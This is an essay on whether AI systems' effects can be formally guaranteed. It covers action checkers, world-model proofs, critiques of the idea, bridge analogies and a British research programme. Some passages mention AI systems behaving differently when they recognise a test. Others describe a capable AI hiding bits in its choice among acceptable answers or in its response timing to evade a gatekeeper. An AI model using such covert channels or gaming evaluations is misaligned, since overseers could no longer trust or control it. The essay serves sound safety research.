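A rule on actions can prohibit a harm if the checker can detect that harm from the proposed action, the history and a few reliable facts. Such harms include sending labelled data to an outside address, spending more than a fixed amount, changing protected files, contacting a server that is not on an approved list and acting without permission. For example, LeanGuard can require a customer to confirm the exact change to an order, and the agent cannot reuse that confirmation for a different change.

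Other harms depend on what the content means. Sankar and colleagues found that attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with the checker, compared with 41.0% without it. A medical agent can give a wrong diagnosis without calling any tool. A list of permitted recipients does not stop an agent from sending one of them a misleading email, and a rule about permitted actions does not determine their physical effects.

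A company can require a person to approve every outgoing email, and a proof can establish that no email goes out without approval. The person still has to notice when an email is misleading, and Meijer warns that people who see too many requests start clicking "Allow" without reading them. A language model could judge the emails instead, but the guarantee would then be only as good as the model's judgement.

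Programming agents are a partial exception. An agent with permission to edit a program can introduce a fault without breaking any rule about files. A proof about the finished program could expose the fault, provided someone has specified the behaviour it violates.

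## Whether an AI system's effects on the world can be guaranteed

A checker can stop an AI agent from opening a valve without permission. To show that opening the valve will not flood a street, someone also has to describe the pipes and the water. Some researchers want to write such descriptions in mathematics and let powerful AI systems act only when a proof shows that the effects will be acceptable. Both supporters and critics of this idea have cited bridges in their arguments.

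### The proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, called building such systems the only path to artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most tasks, that people could be sure of controlling. They pointed out that an AI system's calculations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. Nobody would therefore have to understand how the system chose its actions, as long as it supplied a proof that each action it recommended was safe. They believed people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define "guardrails" for these proofs.

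Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a broader family of designs with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces evidence, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

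Without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. A specification that nobody gets hurt is about the effects of those outputs, so verifying it requires a world model. The model also has to allow for unknowns that people can put a probability on, such as the failure of a tested part, and for unknowns that they cannot.

The word "guaranteed" suggests certainty, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept weaker results too. One of the paper's authors, Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives examples like these:

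| Kind of guarantee | Example |
|---|---|
| Proof that something never happens | Two subsystems never run at the same time |
| Proven limit on a probability | The chance that a part exceeds 15 °C is at most 1% |
| Estimate that is proven to approach a correct limit | The limit is currently estimated at 1%, but more computation may change it |

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in an AI system. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Even a good test result may not hold if conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without help. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but other drivers may later become more aggressive around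 it. The inference about the failure rate is also rather weak, since a car that failed on average once per million miles would still complete the test 37% of the time.

They cite bridges as a precedent. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and they credit a deeper theoretical understanding with reducing the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The modern figure fits the American collapse rate given earlier, about 0.2% per decade. But steel, construction and inspection improved over the same period, so better theory cannot explain the whole reduction.

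### A worked example: the water tank

Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a water tank. The tank holds 100 cubic metres, and the pump adds at most 5 per minute. The specification is that the tank never overflows. Nobody can predict how much water people will use, so the world model's only assumption about their use is that they never put any water back.

A simple program, the gatekeeper, reads the level every minute. If the level is 90 or less, the AI may run the pump freely until the next reading. If the level is above 90, the gatekeeper sends the pump a stop command and keeps it off until the level falls back to 90. The pump may take up to a minute to stop.

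If the tank starts at 90 or less, it cannot overflow. After any reading of 90 or less, the next reading is at most 95. If that reading is above 90, the gatekeeper stops the pump, which can add at most 5 more, so the level never exceeds 100. This is true whatever the AI does and however little water people use.

The model assumes very little about demand, but its assumptions are true and are all the proof needs. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it covers everything that can happen and perhaps some things that cannot. The beam calculation worked in the same way, because a load of 36 kN/m covered every lighter pattern of traffic. Ammann also describes a general version of the gatekeeper's method, in which a backup controller takes over before an advanced one can do anything the backup could not correct. The verifier then needs to check only a step or two ahead.

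The proof does not rule out an overflow if the model is wrong. If the gauge reads 3 cubic metres too low, the water can reach 103 cubic metres. Designers who know how accurate the gauge is can lower the threshold from 90 to 87. If the gauge also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking each year, and nothing else can go wrong, they can still prove that the chance of an overflow is at most 1 in 1,000 per year. But they may not know that a gutter carries rainwater into the tank, in which case the true chance may be higher.

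### Dickson's objections

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs will not provide strong guarantees against the most serious dangers from AI in the near term. Its main example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. The rover's engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify that bugs in the onboard software would not cause it to fail. They proved nothing about the physical landing, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Removing every software fault would have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

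He thinks that most of the dangers people fear from AI are much harder to model than a landing. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to people, scientists would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need measurements to start from. Google researchers produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data when they mapped about a millionth of one brain.

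Dickson adds that a proof about a DNA synthesis machine would not show that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof. Inspectors would have to keep taking the machine apart to check. Cryptographic methods like those in FlashProve can help show which software a machine is running, but not whether someone has altered its hardware.

Dickson is right that the proofs concern models, as Smith and Fetzer argued before him. His virus example is less convincing, because simulation is only one way to prove something, as the beam calculation shows. Omohundro also says that he and Tegmark never proposed to prove DNA harmless. They wanted a biosafety board to approve a list of sequences, and they wanted a proof that the machine could make no others. Such a rule is as easy to state as the rules on agents' actions in the previous section, although the board could still approve a dangerous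 sequence by mistake.

Ammann suggests a more ambitious check of whether any protein made by a virus could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus could not infect people, and nobody would need to simulate a whole body. The check would reject some useful gene therapies and would miss a virus that destroys crops. Ammann admits that it is beyond current abilities.

Dickson expected AI to help more with proofs than with models and specifications. AI systems have since become extremely good at proofs, but this does not answer his objection. He thought AI would help greatly with modelling only once it was superhuman, which would be too late. For complex physical systems, there is still little evidence for or against this view.

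### The argument about bridges

Dickson had written that people could at best obtain guarantees about rough approximations of a physical system, over short periods. In an online discussion of the essay, Omohundro replied that the world has about 5 million bridges, that many have lasted for centuries, and that engineers build new ones with justified confidence. He proposed writing the engineers' design rules in Lean. An AI system that designed a bridge would have to prove that its design followed the rules, and anyone could check the proof.

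Another participant objected that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. An AI system trying to make it fall could search for a design that satisfied every rule and still collapsed. The participant expected to find such a design easily, even without an AI system's help.

The participant gave no example of such a design, but the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was one. It passed the usual checks and fell because of flutter. A saboteur who understood flutter could have submitted the same drawings. Current rules cover flutter, but nobody has shown that they cover every other way a bridge can fail. EN 1990 does not account for gross mistakes or sabotage.

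Omohundro answered that a proof would still change whom people have to trust, because a client who now relies on an expert, who may be incompetent or corrupt, could check a proof without trusting its author. He agreed that today's engineering rules would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He thought this made proof more necessary, because testers can find weaknesses but cannot show that none remain, whereas a proof can cover everything a stated class of adversaries might do.

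With a proof, no one has to trust the designer's word that a design follows the rules. But the proof makes the designer's intentions irrelevant only if every design that follows the rules is safe, which the other participant denied. Omohundro is also right about the limits of testing, but a proof may still fail to stop an adversary, who may do something outside the stated class. In his own example, if someone tampers with the manufacture of a steel beam, the engineer's model of the beam may no longer be true.

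His claim that a proof of safety must exist for any system that is actually safe is too strong. He cited a theorem that Gödel proved in 1929, which shows that any statement true in every situation that fits a given set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A real system may be safe because of something the axioms leave out. A water tank might never overflow because it has a drain near the top, but nobody could prove this from a model without the drain.

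### What bridges are evidence for

The argument conflates three claims: that a design follows the rules, that the rules protect well enough against ordinary hazards, and that they protect well enough against an adversary.

Bridge engineering supports the claim that people can check whether a design follows rules, since designers and independent checkers do this for every major bridge. A proof assistant could make the arithmetic more reliable, but engineers would still have to judge, for example, whether a deck braces a beam against buckling.

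Bridges also provide good evidence that engineering rules can deal with ordinary hazards. Design mistakes caused very few of the American bridge failures counted earlier, although the true share is probably higher. The evidence comes from long experience as well as calculation, because engineers have revised the rules after failures. It is weaker where conditions change after construction, as they did when larger ships began to pass under the Key Bridge.

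Bridges provide almost no evidence that rules can withstand an adversary, because wind and traffic are not directed at a structure's weakest point. Suppose one in a million combinations of loads would bring down a bridge, and the bridge undergoes 1,000 random combinations a year. Its chance of collapse is then about 1 in 1,000 per year. An attacker who simulates 10 million random combinations has a better than 99.99% chance of finding a fatal one, and then only has to apply it to the bridge. Engineers do strengthen some bridges against explosives or ramming, but only up to a chosen size of charge or vehicle.

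Computer security offers better evidence about adversaries. A proof that covers every input to a program also covers malicious inputs. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme, cites HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA. In the project, expert attackers spent a long time trying to break into machines that ran verified software, including a manned helicopter, and the verified parts withstood the attacks.

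Even attacks through software can exploit physics that a proof's model of the hardware omits. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents would not rule this out.

### Moving the difficulty into the model

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes the more general objection that proving a system safe in a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test programs, and likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much. Hatfield-Dodds would rather see researchers ask directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not happen.

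A proof about a system's effects relies on a model of the world, so it can be very useful if that model is easier to check than the system's actions. A proof about a water tank depends on the pump's capacity and the gauge's accuracy, which people can measure, much as a beam calculation depends on tests of the steel. A model of how voters will react to a message is no easier to check than the message itself, so a proof about the message's effects would add little.

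Some people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe do not ask for proof either. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI, answers "No." It gives much the same reason as Dickson, that people may be wrong about how the real world works.

Ammann's reply to the critics defends a narrower proposal than Tegmark and Omohundro's. Ammann does not promise complete safety, try to change an AI system's goals or attempt proofs about the weights of large models. Ammann thinks the proposal suits fields that scientists understand well and in which small disturbances do not grow unpredictably, such as running electricity grids and supply chains. Verified software and hardware could also protect power and water systems from attack. Ammann excludes tasks that depend on what particular people will do, and also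 chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation. Ammann also excludes AI systems clever enough to discover and exploit new physical principles, because any model people have might then fail.

A powerful AI system might hide something harmful in an answer that meets its specification. If 1,024 delivery schedules are acceptable, for example, the choice among them can carry 10 bits of hidden information. Ammann proposes making the system prove that its answer is the only acceptable one. The system can then either give that answer or refuse, and this choice carries at most one bit. One reader pointed out that the system could still send signals through the time it takes to respond. The method also requires a specification that only one answer can meet, and many practical tasks have no such specification.

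Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another complaint was that supporters talk about closed, well-understood fields when asked whether their methods will work, but about powerful general AI when asked why those methods matter. This criticism is fair, because a proof that an AI system runs a grid safely does not control the same system when people use it for something else. Ammann's best answer is that secure infrastructure would limit the damage that a hostile AI system or its user could do.

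Ammann also recommends monitoring a system in use and switching to a backup if it departs from the model. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but thinks a real guarantee would make it pointless. That seems wrong, because monitoring shows whether the guarantee's assumptions still hold. Bridge owners inspect bridges for the same reason, even though engineers verified the designs.

### What researchers have built since

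Most of the results so far concern software. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) recommends having AI write programs with proofs instead of acting directly, an approach he calls "vericoding". At the time, AI systems succeeded on 82% of such tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His group was also working on the messaging app Signal, part of which Google DeepMind has since verified. These projects are good evidence that AI can prove programs correct, but they do not test whether people can guarantee an AI system's physical effects.

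The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, set out to test this in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed from its launch in 2024. The plan was for a "gatekeeper" AI to produce systems with proven limits on risk, for uses such as electricity networks and clinical trials. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists 22 projects on the underlying theory, many about mathematical languages for world models. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to work on applications.

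In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed the specialised AI, for which it had set aside £18 million. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that he would reject every team that applied.

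ARIA then dropped the planned second round of physical applications, as its *Safeguarded AI* programme page explains. It had hoped to show that people could deploy the most dangerous AI more safely through a gatekeeper than through a general chat service. The plan relied on the possibility that developers would not make such AI openly available, which ARIA concluded was no longer realistic.

Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and on tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. In the article *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA invited teams to verify important software in eight-week sprints. By December 2026 the agency was funding eight such projects with £22 million. Some aim to contain AI agents, and another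 to protect code on millions of Android devices.

The application teams could finish their first phase. One of them, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the chains. It is now working with companies to build and test AI systems based on these models. This is useful preparation, but ARIA does not appear to have announced any AI system in use with a proven limit on its physical effects.

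ARIA stopped before fully testing the original idea, so the changes do not show that the idea was wrong. But they move most of the effort into software, where Dickson already agreed that proofs work. Ammann still wants to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices, and is considering another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

### Demonstrations that could change minds

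One small test would be a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it, which Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) proposed among other projects in *Provably Safe AI*. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 that this project would fail, against $1,000 from one of Dalrymple's co-authors. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has verified a design and made at least three copies by the end of 2026, or if someone later picks the lock. The co-author wins if experts have seriously tried to pick it by the end of 2027 and failed. At these odds the co-author breaks even with about a 9% chance of winning, so accepting the bet did not require much confidence.

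Proving that a lock cannot be picked is a good test because the proof has to cover both a physical object and an intelligent adversary. The proof also needs a careful specification of what counts as picking. One participant asked whether it includes using a custom-built device that does something no locksmith has thought of. Using a robot arm to take the key from the owner's pocket presumably would not count.

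In a more relevant demonstration, an AI system would control something like a town's water supply. Its developers would publish the world model, specification and proof in advance, along with the maximum chance of a violation. If they claimed 1% per site per year, 100 sites would have to run for three years without a violation to confirm this with 95% confidence, by the rule used earlier for failure-free tests and assuming the sites fail independently.

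That would test the guarantee only against ordinary hazards. The developers should also pay experts to attack several test sites, including in ways the model does not include, such as tampering with gauges. Other test sites should use the same AI system with conventional safeguards, at the same cost, to show what the proof adds.

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds should become more optimistic if the verified sites stayed within the stated limit, resisted attacks much better than the other sites and supplied water just as well. Omohundro and Ammann should become less optimistic if attackers regularly succeeded through something the model had left out, or if the gatekeeper had to overrule the AI so often that an ordinary controller did the job better.
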